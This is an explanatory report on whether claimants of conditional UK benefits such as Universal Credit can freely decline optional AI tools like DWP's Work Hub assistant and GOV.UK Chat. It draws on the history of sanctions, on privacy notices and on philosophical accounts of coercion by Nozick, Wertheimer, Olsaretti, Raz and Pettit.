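# Can the use of AI be voluntary for people who depend on state benefits?

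## Benefits with conditions and the AI tools offered to claimants

Many state benefits come with conditions. A government pays people who have too little work or none, and in return they must do things such as apply for jobs, and show that they have done them. This is called conditionality. If a claimant (anyone who applies for or receives a benefit) does not meet a condition, the authority may impose a sanction, which means it cuts, suspends or cancels the payment. Governments have recently begun to offer claimants AI tools, such as chatbots that explain official guidance and assistants that help with a CV or suggest vacancies. The British government calls its planned assistant for job seekers optional, but it is much less clear whether people who live on a conditional payment are free to decline such a tool.

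Britain is the main example here because its Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits, enforces their conditions and builds AI tools for people looking for work. *DWP's approach to innovation*, an October 2026 report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, says that around 23 million people receive DWP benefits and pensions and puts the department's welfare spending in 2025-26 at £309.5 billion.

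### How a claim for Universal Credit works

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age with low earnings or none. Most people claim it online. They give details of their income, rent, children and health, then manage the claim through an online account with a "journal", where they exchange messages with the Department for Work and Pensions. In late November 2026 a cyber-attack took the platform down for six days. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026), regular payments continued and jobcentres and phone lines stayed open, so claimants could still reach a person.

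Early in a claim, the claimant meets a work coach, the jobcentre official who agrees the claimant's tasks, checks them and can refer the claimant for a sanction. The two draw up a "claimant commitment", which lists what the claimant will do. A person who will not accept the commitment normally gets no Universal Credit. DWP may expect a healthy single adult without work to spend up to 35 hours a week looking for a job, while a carer or a seriously ill person may have few duties or none. In October 2024 about 3 million claimants were in groups that DWP could require to see a work coach, up from 2.6 million a year earlier, according to the National Audit Office's *Work coach shortage leads DWP to reduce support for Universal Credit claimants*.

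The Welfare Reform Act 2012 lets DWP require claimants to take all reasonable action to find paid work, as well as any particular action it names. The Act's examples include creating and maintaining an online profile. A work coach can therefore add a digital tool to a claimant's list of tasks without a separate law.

Claimants then need evidence of their job search. They may note their applications in the journal, bring emails from employers, or show their phone at the appointment. Jobcentre staff check the evidence at these appointments, which are frequent. UKAuthority, summarising the government's November 2024 white paper on employment support, described a jobcentre service centred on weekly or fortnightly face-to-face meetings.

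A coach who thinks a claimant has missed a meeting or done too little can refer the case to a decision maker, another DWP official. The decision maker asks for the claimant's reasons and judges whether they are good enough. If they aren't, a sanction can take up to the whole standard allowance, the basic part of the payment, for a period that depends on the failure and any earlier ones. The claimant can ask DWP to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal, but the sanction usually starts first.

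All of this depends on a coach having enough time to listen. Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming 'vulnerable' claimants* (November 2026) covered a union's finding that understaffing exposes claimants to inappropriate sanctions and poor support. The union has an interest in more staff, but the auditors, who do not, had already found that a shortage of coaches led DWP to reduce its support.

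### Three kinds of AI that a claimant meets

Public discussion tends to group several different things under "AI in the benefits system". It helps to sort them by what refusing each one would involve.

The first kind is a tool that the claimant uses, such as a chatbot that explains a rule, a program that improves a CV, or an assistant that fills in a form. The claimant refuses it by not opening it.

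AI can also answer or route claimants' contacts with the authority, for instance by asking callers what they are calling about and choosing a queue. Claimants can refuse to use it only if the authority keeps another way to make contact. According to Briefly's *DWP proposes AI chatbots to replace welfare advisors*, Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told MPs that chatbot-style assistants for Universal Credit claimants could eventually become part of frontline support. The headline overstates his remark, which did not announce that any advisers would be replaced.

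Authorities also use AI on claimants, for example to pick out claims that may contain an error. This AI works on records the authority already holds. Claimants do nothing to start it and may never learn that it ran, so they have no chance to decline it.

When a government describes its AI as "optional", the word is normally accurate only for the tool that the claimant uses. Some systems are harder to classify. Work coaches, for instance, have DWP ASK, a generative AI tool that finds the right policy or guidance. It affects what the coach tells the claimant, but the coach, not the claimant, decides whether to use it. A single product can also combine functions, as the British assistant for job seekers is meant to do.

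### Advice and job-search tools in Britain

In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) chose Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant will serve job seekers first. Futurescot reported that it will be "entirely optional", with a pilot due later in the year. Anthropic says it will give career advice, help people find training, explain what support exists and send them to the right service. It will also remember earlier conversations, and the company promises that users can control what it remembers and opt out at any time.

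The supplier made that promise before a pilot existed. The promise also covers only the claimant's dealings with the software, but the risk to a claimant comes mostly from officials who might see the information it holds. Only a privacy notice that names those officials could settle who has access. It is unclear whether the pilot has begun.

DWP has a separate product, the AI Work Assistant. The Star's *Starmer to roll out UK job centre tools* reported that in June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a three-month trial of the assistant, which gives career advice and helps with job applications. He called it a "job centre in your pocket". The assistant is part of Work Hub, the digital site of the new Jobs and Careers Service, according to the National Careers Service's *Service is changing*. The government's plan, *Jobs and careers service*, gave October 2026 as the launch date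 for the combined service in England. In *DWP update on the Jobs and Careers Service*, CDI, the professional body for careers advisers, expected digital tools to be the main way into the service. Three months from June ended in September, but it is not yet clear what DWP learned from the trial.

The assistant covers jobs and careers only. DWP's *Work Hub terms of use*, dated May 2026, rule out advice about benefits, so a claimant cannot use the assistant to find out whether a training course would put their payment at risk. The terms also warn that answers may be false, incomplete or misleading, that no person checks them first, and that DWP takes no responsibility for them, so a claimant who follows a bad suggestion bears the consequences.

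DWP's *Work Hub privacy policy*, in the version of June 2026, tells users: "You can choose whether you use this service." It is less clear about who may see their data. The service holds the user's email address, CVs and job searches. DWP keeps anonymised records of chats and account activity for up to 24 months, and the policy says of these: "We do not use it for benefit claims." This promise is valuable but narrow, because it comes directly after the passage about anonymised records, and the policy makes no matching promise about a named person's CVs and searches. The policy also states, near the top: "We may use your information for any of our purposes." Checking whether claimants meet their commitments is one of DWP's purposes. One stated use of the anonymised records is to help people who report a problem with their account, but it is hard to see how a record that no one can link to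 a person would do that.

The doubt concerns more than drafting. According to a government blog post from March 2026, *Building a Modern Employment Service* (2026), the new service will let DWP see what activities people on Universal Credit have carried out and "how customers are meeting the commitments agreed with their Work Coach". This moves the evidence-and-check stage of a claim into the same service that offers the CV builder and the assistant.

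The post and the policy do not necessarily contradict each other, since the post sets out a plan for the whole service and the policy describes a website at an early date. DWP also promises in the terms of use to tell users about any big change and ask for their agreement again, and in the blog post it describes using government data to tailor support "always with transparency and consent". Even so, a claimant who trusted the June policy would be trusting an arrangement that the department had already said it planned to change.

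GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the guidance on GOV.UK, has had far more public testing than either assistant. The Government Digital Service, the part of DSIT that built it, ran two pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people with a test version of the GOV.UK phone app asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the first benchmark to 90%, and that the tool answered 88% of the questions within its scope. Assessors passed an answer only if it met every standard of published guidance, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. A partial answer matters more for a claimant than for most users, because the claimant could miss a change that DWP expects them to report.

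The team's satisfaction figures deserve less weight. It found that 73% of app users thought the tool useful and 64% were satisfied, but it lists only 45 survey responses for the app study, and everyone in that study had volunteered to run test software on an iPhone. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how the tool would suit someone with an old phone and little mobile data.

In March 2026 the team planned to release GOV.UK Chat to all app users first and to begin testing it across the website later in the year. Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025), a page last revised in 2026, now presents the chatbot as part of the public app. The team eventually wants the chatbot to hand users over to a department's support staff, which would make it a way to contact departments as well as a source of advice.

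Work Hub relies on "public task", a legal basis that lets an authority process data to do its job, whether or not the person agrees. GOV.UK Chat relies instead on the user's consent, according to its notice for test users (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat*, 2025). Conversations stay on the servers for 12 months, even if the user clears the history from the phone. The chatbot has no access to the Universal Credit service, but the Government Digital Service will share data where the law requires it, for example under a court order or to prevent fraud.

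DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record of how the system works, states that within government, members of the GOV.UK AI team can read the questions if they have permission. It also states that the chatbot neither makes decisions nor assists in them. A filter rejects any question that contains a phone number, an email address or a card number, but a question such as "do I have to declare ten hours of cash work?" would pass. A nervous claimant might prefer not to type such a question, although nothing suggests that anyone has used one against a claimant. The chatbot also offers some protection that Work Hub lacks, because its owner is not the department that pays the benefit.

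### Choosing claims for review

DWP's newest use of AI on claimants concerns the Targeted Case Review. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes this as a check that a person receives the correct amount of Universal Credit. The review may find overpayment, underpayment or possible fraud. The title of *Millions Reviewed*, a September 2026 report by York Law School researchers who have studied the reviews with the Unit, gives some idea of their scale.

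On 19 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that helps to identify Universal Credit claims for review. DWP says that staff will make all the decisions, which is relevant to the legal rules on automated decisions. Researchers warn that the selection could disadvantage some groups of claimants.

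Four weeks earlier, a minister had told Parliament that DWP does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Both statements can be true. A review is not a fraud investigation, though it may lead to one, and "directly" does not rule out a model flagging claims to an official who then refers them. But a claimant who heard only the minister's answer might well conclude that models play no part in choosing which claims DWP examines.

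Claimants cannot opt out of this model, since an optional check would miss the people it most needs to reach. The objections to it concern accuracy and fairness. The model also matters for the optional tools, because the department that runs Work Hub also selects claims for scrutiny, and claimants may reasonably wonder whether what they do on the site could count for or against them. Work Hub's privacy policy describes no such link, but its sentence about "any of our purposes" does not rule one out.

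### Examples outside Britain

The United States opened America.gov in September 2026. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a portal, built with Google's help, that draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, eligibility, forms and deadlines. The portal currently only provides information, but it is due to support applications and renewals from 2027. How much claimants lose by avoiding it will then depend on how well the older ways of applying still work.

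Singapore began a public test of a similar chatbot in August 2026. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reported that, according to the agencies behind it, the chatbot does not replace helplines or the officers who speak with the public. This commits the agencies to a human route, meaning a way to get the same service from a person without the AI tool. Both portals serve the whole population and neither checks anyone's job search, so they put less pressure on users than a tool run by a benefits authority.

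At the other end of the range, Michigan used an automated system that claimants had not chosen. The state introduced it in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment insurance, and it falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced penalties of up to $100,000.

### The question

A tool is formally optional when the authority says that people can choose whether to use it and no rule requires them to. The GOV.UK assistant, the AI Work Assistant and GOV.UK Chat are all formally optional. A tool is effectively compulsory when it is formally optional but the person has no way of refusing it that they could reasonably accept. The question is when a person is free to refuse a tool that no rule requires them to use.

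Suppose a work coach suggests Work Hub at a fortnightly appointment and the claimant would rather not use it. She can say so without breaking any rule, but she must still complete her hours of job search and prove it some other way. The coach whose suggestion she turned down will judge that proof two weeks later. A claimant with savings and a job offer could turn down the same suggestion without worrying about it.

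## What makes a choice voluntary

A claimant who lives on a conditional payment may feel she has no choice about using an optional AI tool. Philosophers disagree about whether she is right. Some ask what other people have done to her, particularly whether anyone has threatened her. Others ask what she would have left if she refused, or how much power someone else has over her.

For example, a work coach at a jobcentre might invite a claimant with no savings to use an AI job adviser and tell her that it is optional. The claimant would rather talk to a person, but she says yes.

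### Threats, offers and what would otherwise happen

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" shaped the modern debate. In the slightly simplified version of his conditions given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q into not doing A when P wants to stop Q from doing A, credibly tells Q that P will respond to A in a way that makes doing it worse than not doing it, and Q holds back at least partly to avoid that response. If A is refusing to use the AI adviser, the coach coerces the claimant when the coach wants her to use it, credibly tells her that refusing will cost her money, and she agrees at least partly for that reason.

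Threats are hard to distinguish from ordinary offers because both can take the same form. A robber could say "your money or your life", and so could a company that sells a life-saving drug. Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by a baseline, which is what would otherwise have happened to the person who receives the proposal. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave her worse off than this baseline, and an offer if it would not. The robber makes a threat because his victim would normally have kept both her money and her life.

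But "what would otherwise have happened" can mean what normally happens or what morality requires. Kiener, in *Coercion*, another encyclopedia entry, calls these the statistical and moral baselines. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day, and who one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer by the statistical baseline, because the slave is normally beaten, but a threat by the moral baseline, which rules out both the beating and the slavery. Nozick would use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

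The same problem could arise at a jobcentre. Suppose coaches had for years cut the payments of anyone who refused the AI adviser. A claimant who refused would then lose no more than people in her position usually lose, so under the statistical baseline the coach would be offering her a way to keep her money. By that standard, an authority could turn any threat into an offer by carrying it out often enough. A baseline set by her preferences gives a more sensible answer here, but it can't settle every case. People would also prefer free electricity, yet few would say that a supplier coerces its customers by cutting off those who don't pay.

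A threat must also be serious enough. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, expressed this as a formula. If A is now the act that P demands and T is the consequence that P threatens, P coerces Q only if

u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n

where u is the value of an outcome to Q and n is a threshold. Zimmerman doubted that anyone could say exactly where n lies. He had no clear view, for example, on a man who pays $199 to stop someone throwing ink on his $200 blazer. Even so, the formula explains why savings matter. A sanction of a few hundred pounds is a nuisance to a claimant with money in the bank, but it may cost a claimant without any her rent, so the same words from the same coach can coerce one and not the other.

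### What the authority owes her

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) counts a proposal as a threat if it would leave someone worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating one of their rights. The threat is coercive only if the person also has no reasonable choice except to give in. Philosophers call this account moralised because applying it requires a prior moral judgement. It fits many ordinary reactions. In Kiener's example, an employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercing the employee, but one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" is not.

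For the claimant, the test begins with what the department owes her. If it owes her the payment for as long as she looks for work, a coach who tells her it will stop because she refused an optional tool is threatening her. If Parliament had rightly made using the tool a condition of the benefit, the same statement would not be a threat.

A pair of cases in Dougherty's *Why does duress undermine consent?* (2019) favours an approach of this sort, at least for consent. A man wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling club. In one version, he says he will otherwise stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost it the same amount. The owner lets him in both times, under equal financial pressure, but only the consent given under the threat of slander is invalid. Dougherty concludes that a loss of voluntariness can't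 explain the invalidity, which depends instead on whether the owner has a legitimate complaint about the penalty.

Zimmerman objects that moralised accounts of coercion turn a question about freedom into one about rights. Socialists and defenders of the free market have long argued about whether a poor worker's wage bargain is coercive, and both sides thought they were arguing about freedom. If coercion depends on rights, they must first settle who has which rights, and once they have, asking whether the bargain is coercive adds nothing. Kiener reports another objection, that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman even though the threat is legitimate.

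Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. Dougherty asks when a "yes" gives someone else permission to act, while Zimmerman asks when a person is free.

### Whether she could reasonably refuse

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick extended the moralised view. He argued that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses the job voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. Olsaretti argued in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) that this definition contains "fatal mistakes" and that libertarian defences of the unrestricted market depend on it.

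Olsaretti holds that a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. She distinguishes this from freedom, which she takes to be the absence of anything that prevents an action. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave because nobody stops her, but she stays only because she would die on the way, so she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy's city has a fence that nobody can cross, so she is not free to leave. She still stays voluntarily, because she is happy there and would stay anyway.

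Whether an alternative is acceptable does not depend on the person's own opinion. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, gives the example of a guest who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink but is not forced to drink it. Olsaretti suggests well-being as the standard, and Colburn adds that an alternative is unacceptable only if it would do the person more harm than anyone could reasonably expect her to bear. An option does not become unacceptable merely because another is much better. Harm to people whose welfare she treats as her own also counts, so a sanction that left a claimant's children short of food would matter as much as one that left her hungry.

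Colburn also shows that, under this definition, whether an act is voluntary depends on what the person believes. A robber points an empty gun at a bank manager named Hilda, who thinks it is loaded and opens the safe. She could safely refuse, but she acts because she believes she can't, so her act is not voluntary. Later the robber points a loaded gun at another manager, Grace, who has heard Hilda's story and thinks the gun is empty. Grace opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. Her act is voluntary, even though she would have been killed if she had refused.

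In her reply to Colburn, also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti accepts the point about beliefs but rejects his view that only harm to the person can make an alternative unacceptable. She thinks the alternative's moral character can matter too. Suppose the claimant could avoid the AI adviser only by inventing job applications. On Colburn's view, a dislike of lying would not make her use of the adviser less voluntary, but on Olsaretti's it could.

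Of all the accounts, hers comes closest to the test for an effectively compulsory tool.

### The range of her options and the power of others

Joseph Raz considered a person's whole life rather than the single choice that Olsaretti considers. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that people are autonomous when they largely shape their own lives. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, by which Raz meant freedom from coercion and manipulation. In one of his examples, a woman lives on a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. She makes many choices, but they are all about staying alive, so her range of options is not adequate.

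Raz's account is a poor test of a single request, because accepting or refusing one chatbot hardly changes anyone's range of options. It is a better test of requirements that accumulate. A claimant may have to log her applications, attend appointments, answer messages and now use an AI adviser, all to protect one payment. Each task is small, but together they can mean that most of her decisions are about keeping that payment.

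"Adequate" is also vague. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that people should aim for the best range of options rather than an adequate one, and that even an adequate range demands more than most writers suppose. He adds that an environment that supports autonomy is conservative in some ways, which makes it hard to combine with eagerly adopting new technology. This is a reason to be careful about replacing advisers whom claimants already know how to use.

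In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that domination makes people unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them. For Pettit, one person dominates another when he can interfere in the other's choices at will, with nothing to make him take the other's interests into account. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes can do as he likes, but only while the master stays kind, so he watches the master's mood and tries to please him. Pettit's later test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

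Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who define freedom as the absence of interference, reply that power matters only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. In their view, a slave whose master will certainly never interfere has lost very little freedom. Pettit answers that the slave still lives by the master's permission. The dispute matters less for a claimant, since she can rarely know how likely her coach is to use the power.

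### One claimant, four versions

The table changes one fact about the case at a time. In each version the claimant says yes because of the fact in the left-hand column.

| What happens if she refuses | Nozick | Wertheimer | Olsaretti | Raz | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coach will penalise her, and says so | Coercion | Coercion, if the department owes her the payment | Not voluntary | She lacks independence | Unfree |
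| The coach might penalise her | No coercion unless someone makes or implies a threat | As Nozick | Depends on the risk and the harm | Unclear | Unfree, unless something checks the coach |
| She waits three weeks for a person | Depends on the usual wait | Depends on the wait the department owes her | Voluntary, if she can manage the wait | Depends on what else she can do | Depends on who controls the wait |
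| Nothing, but she believes the coach will penalise her | No coercion | No coercion | Not voluntary | Unclear | Free, if a rule really binds the coach |

The accounts come closest to agreement when the coach is certain to penalise her, but they still differ over mixed motives. Suppose she fears the penalty but is also curious about the adviser, and would have agreed out of curiosity alone. For Nozick, the coach coerces her because fear was part of her reason. On Colburn's version of Olsaretti's account, she acts voluntarily because she does not act only to avoid the penalty.

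British claimants are closer to facing a possible penalty, since the law lets a coach turn a suggested tool into a required task. Nobody has threatened the claimant, so Nozick's conditions for coercion are not met, but that conclusion seems too generous to the coach. Dougherty describes a man who lets someone pinch him because he has reliable information that this person smashes the glasses of anyone who refuses. The man's consent is invalid even though nobody threatened him. A jobcentre's reputation for punishing awkward claimants could invalidate their consent in the same way. On Olsaretti's account, much depends on how bad the worst result would be. A one-in-twenty chance of losing a month's money may be a reasonable risk for someone with savings, but not for someone who would then be unable to pay the rent.

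Pettit gives the clearest verdict on this version, though it would depend on what limits the coach. The separate decision maker and the right of appeal do limit the coach, but they may work too slowly for a claimant with no savings, who could fall behind on her bills before she wins her case.

Whether the three-week wait makes the choice less voluntary depends on how long claimants waited before the AI tool was introduced. If they always waited three weeks for an adviser, the coach is offering them a faster extra option. If they used to wait three days, and the department moved its advisers elsewhere when it introduced the tool, refusing the tool now means a much longer wait than before. Zimmerman argues that some offers are coercive. In his example, a destitute man on an island accepts a job for very little pay. The employer coerces him if the employer has kept him there by preventing anyone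 from building boats, because the man's options should be compared with what he could have had without that interference. An authority that cuts its human service and then presents the AI tool as the quick route does something similar, and its claimants have no other benefits office to go to.

A claimant who wrongly believes that refusal will cost her money is in Hilda's position. She does not act voluntarily, even though the coach has not coerced her. The department could not reply that she should have read the notice because, as Colburn argues, a person who could have informed herself earlier still acts non-voluntarily if she sincerely believes that she has no alternative. A claimant is in Grace's position if she happily uses the adviser, sure that it is optional, when her coach would in fact have penalised a refusal. She acts voluntarily, but her contentment is not evidence that refusing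 is safe.

### Why a patient can consent to life-saving surgery

People often agree to something because the alternative is terrible, and their consent is still valid. A patient with appendicitis agrees to an operation because she may die without it. She has no acceptable alternative, so her choice is not voluntary on Olsaretti's definition, but her consent still permits the surgeon to operate. If desperate need doesn't invalidate the patient's consent, it is hard to see why it should invalidate a benefit claimant's.

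One response is to accept the conclusion about the patient. According to the LSU Law Center, consent to medical care is truly voluntary only when it would be reasonable to reject the care, but a patient who can't reasonably refuse all treatment might still have chosen a different treatment. Similarly, the claimant may have no real choice about looking for work, but she can have one about whether to do it with software or with a person.

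Most philosophers would rather say that the patient's consent is valid and explain why. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, describes the common view that natural misfortune leaves consent valid, while coercion by the person who receives the consent does not. The surgeon did not cause the appendicitis, so the consent is valid, but a surgeon who obtained the same signature at gunpoint would have no permission to operate. Millum's explanation is that someone who makes a powerful and illegitimate threat takes control of a decision that belongs to the patient, and a disease does not.

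Who gains may also matter. Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. The millionaire did not cause the illness, but he uses it to get what he wants, and Feinberg thought the offer coercive. Others would call it exploitation. In *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements*, Wilkinson (2015) says that a person is exploited when she gets an unfairly bad deal and her consent to it is also defective.

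The fact that someone gains from another person's consent is weak evidence that the consent is invalid, because surgeons also get paid. Consent can also be invalid when the person who receives it isn't seeking any gain. Dougherty describes a man who knows he will lose control and smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her. He warns her for her own sake, but her consent to the pinch is still invalid. So who creates the pressure matters more than who benefits. If the person creating the pressure also benefits, that is mainly a reason to look more closely at how they got consent.

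A benefits department that asks a claimant to use an AI adviser differs from a surgeon who tells a patient to fast before an operation. The department might argue that it, too, is offering relief on certain terms from a problem it did not cause. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* makes a related point about clinical trials, that almost every voluntary agreement comes with conditions and that desperate people can still agree to them voluntarily. But the patient fasts because the operation would otherwise be dangerous, whereas the department can pay the claimant without her using the adviser. The department also created the sanction she fears, and it gains if she agrees, because software takes up less of its coaches' time.

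The comparison with surgery therefore shows that need alone does not invalidate consent. A poor claimant can consent to using a helpful tool even if she uses it because she badly wants a job. But the comparison does not show that her consent is valid when the authority also penalises her for refusing.

The body that offers the tool is sometimes not the one that can impose the penalty, as with GOV.UK Chat. Millum argues that an illegitimate threat from a third party also makes consent invalid, but that the recipient of the consent may sometimes go ahead if that is a reasonable joint decision for them and the victim. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, holds instead that the consent is valid if the victim's options include everything the recipient has a duty to offer, and none that the recipient has a duty not to offer because they reduce autonomy. On either view, the chatbot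 team may answer a frightened claimant's question. It would still be wrong to treat her use of the chatbot as proof that she was free to avoid it.

### Whether the conditions are fair

Many people think that a state may attach conditions to benefits, and the best-known philosophical defence of this view relies on reciprocity. In *The Civic Minimum* (2003), the political theorist Stuart White argued that people who willingly share in what others produce owe a reasonable contribution in return, if they can make one. In his view, someone who could work but chooses to live on others' work takes unfair advantage of them. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson defended a similar idea, "fair workfare", in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996).

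Under White's argument, the state can demand a contribution only if it gives people a fair chance to make one, which includes decent opportunities and protection from poverty. Caring for children or sick relatives counts as a contribution. He also thought that the duty to contribute applies to rich people who live on inherited wealth, but work coaches don't check how they spend their time. A government that enforces the duty only against the poor therefore can't fully rely on his argument.

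Philippe Van Parijs rejects the starting point. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995) he argued that good jobs are scarce, so people who hold them have taken more than an equal share of a common resource. He concludes that they owe something to those without jobs, including people who would rather surf than work, and that the state should pay everyone an unconditional income. Karl Widerquist, another defender of basic income, argues that people cooperate voluntarily only if they have the power to say no, which a person without property or an income of her own lacks. White replies to such arguments that an unconditional income would let some people live off the efforts of others. He has the better case where work is available on decent terms, but where it isn't, claimants can't fulfil a duty to contribute.

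Even if White is right, he has shown only that a condition is justified, not that people meet it voluntarily. Most people think income tax is justified, but it isn't optional. A person may also freely agree to a request that nobody should have made. Moralised accounts such as Wertheimer's tend to combine the questions of whether a condition is justified and whether people meet it voluntarily, because they hold that a justified threat does not coerce. For optional AI tools, it is better to treat these questions separately. Otherwise an authority could argue that its conditions are fair and conclude that everyone who meets them does so voluntarily.

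Reciprocity could justify requiring claimants to look for work, but a claimant who spends 35 hours a week on applications has met that requirement whether or not she used a chatbot. An authority might answer that coaches are expensive and that a fair return includes using the cheaper service. That is a serious argument for making the tool compulsory, but an authority that relied on it would have to say openly that using the tool was a condition of receiving benefits, defend that condition and let claimants appeal.

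### Five conditions for a voluntary choice

No single account covers all the cases above. Nozick and Wertheimer explain what is wrong with a penalty, but their accounts are little help when a claimant is mistaken about whether she faces one. Olsaretti's account covers her mistake, but not how to weigh a small risk of a large loss. Pettit explains why a coach's good intentions are not enough. Those intentions also give the claimant little reason to believe she can safely refuse, because she can't check them and her next coach may not share them.

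In an older sense of "voluntary", an act is voluntary only if the person meant to do it. Defaults can fail this condition, since a claimant may be in a service only because she never left it. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* adds that an influence can invalidate consent because it is illegitimate, for example when a researcher breaks a professional duty by nudging a volunteer into a trial.

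For the rest of this report, a claimant's use of an AI tool is voluntary if it meets these conditions:

1. She has decided to use it. Someone asked her, and nobody tricked or steered her into the answer.
2. Nobody will penalise her for refusing. Her payments, her tasks and the way officials judge her will be the same as if nobody had offered her the tool.
3. She has an alternative that she could reasonably accept, given her money, her health and her time.
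4. Officials can't penalise a refusal even if they want to, because a rule forbids it and someone enforces the rule in time to protect her.
5. She knows that she can refuse and what will happen if she does, and she has good reason to believe it.

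## How the risk of a sanction turns an optional tool into a required one

If an optional AI tool also records a claimant's job search, declining it means giving up the easiest proof that she is looking for work.

### From a record to a sanction

Suppose a claimant must spend 35 hours a week looking for a job and proves it with journal notes and a few emails. Her jobcentre then recommends an AI assistant that finds vacancies, drafts applications and logs each one with a date. The assistant is optional, but claimants who use it bring their work coach a complete list that can be checked in seconds.

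Coaches have good reason to like such a list. *Found anything yet?* (Olejniczak and Harrison, 2025), a study for the charity Citizens Advice, found that appointments typically last ten minutes and that claimants spend most of that time showing they have met their commitments. There was one coach for every 177 claimants in March 2024. In the staff survey that Disability News Service covered, 76.6% of the 4,744 union members who replied said that DWP had too few staff. A coach that busy will find a log easier to accept than a handful of screenshots. The claimant's own notes now look sparse beside everyone else's, even though they are as good as before and the rules about evidence are the same.

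After a few months the coach comes to expect the log, and a claimant who has none must explain why. The coach decides whether her explanation is good enough. Olejniczak and Harrison think that coaches need this discretion to tailor their help, but their interviewees also described coaches who disagreed about the rules, for instance about whether an evening course counted towards the 35 hours. One claimant had six coaches in less than a year. A claimant who persuades one coach that she has a good reason for avoiding the assistant may have to persuade the next one too.

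Several claimants told the researchers that they were afraid to question a coach's suggestion in case the coach labelled them difficult or work-shy. The interviews covered only 15 claimants and 10 advisers, and the researchers warn that recruiting through Citizens Advice offices probably brought in more people with bad experiences. The interviews are good evidence that some claimants have this fear, but not a reliable guide to how common it is.

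If the coach does not accept the claimant's explanation for not having a log from the assistant, the case can go to a decision maker for a sanction. The coach would normally cite too little evidence of job search, which already counted as a failure before the assistant existed. No rule has required the claimant to use the assistant, but her choice changed when the log became the easiest proof, when the coach began to expect it, and when she had to justify not having one. Using the assistant becomes a formal requirement only if the coach adds it to her list of tasks, and by then she may have been using it for months.

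A coach's suggestion can be an obligation even when it sounds like advice. Big Issue's *DWP penalises universal credit claimant despite getting new job* reports that Beth, a 23-year-old from Leicestershire, was sanctioned after she forgot to apply for a role her coach had suggested. The coach knew that Beth had an offer for a different job, which she had received after six months of searching. DWP already has a digital tool that brings vacancies and support schemes together for coaches. Its guidance on the tool, *Manage Jobs and Opportunities overview*, has sections on requiring claimants to apply for jobs and on what happens when they fail to.

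### Universal Jobmatch

Britain has already been through much of this sequence with simpler technology. In 2012 the government launched Universal Jobmatch, a website that automatically matched CVs to vacancies. Use of the site was "entirely voluntary" at first, and almost two million people had registered by 4 March 2013. That day, in the press release *Jobseekers required to use Universal Jobmatch*, the government announced that from 1 March advisers (now called work coaches) could order people on Jobseeker's Allowance to use it. Jobseeker's Allowance is an unemployment benefit that Universal Credit has since largely replaced. Advisers gave the order through a Jobseeker's Direction, a formal instruction to take a particular step. A claimant who refused without good reason could lose the benefit, though a decision maker had the final say.

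Mark Hoban, the employment minister, argued that people who receive the allowance must prove they are doing everything they can to find a job. With 460,000 employers posting jobs on the site, he said, "you have to ask why" someone would refuse to use it. A person who avoids that many employers may indeed not be looking very hard, but she may also dislike putting her CV on a public database. DWP knew of reports that bogus employers had used the site to collect personal data, and it gave its staff a factsheet to reassure claimants.

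DWP's *Freedom of Information request 2014-1867* (2014) contains the instructions that advisers worked from. An adviser could direct a claimant to create a profile and a public CV only if this was reasonable for that person. It might not be for someone with a learning difficulty, poor English or no affordable internet access. The adviser then had to check the person's job search by other means and record the reason, so that staff would not ask again at every visit. A claimant who objected to cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's device, could use a jobcentre computer instead. DWP kept these protections after it made the site compulsory for most people.

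Advisers could not order anyone to let DWP look inside their account. DWP told them: "this is their decision not ours".

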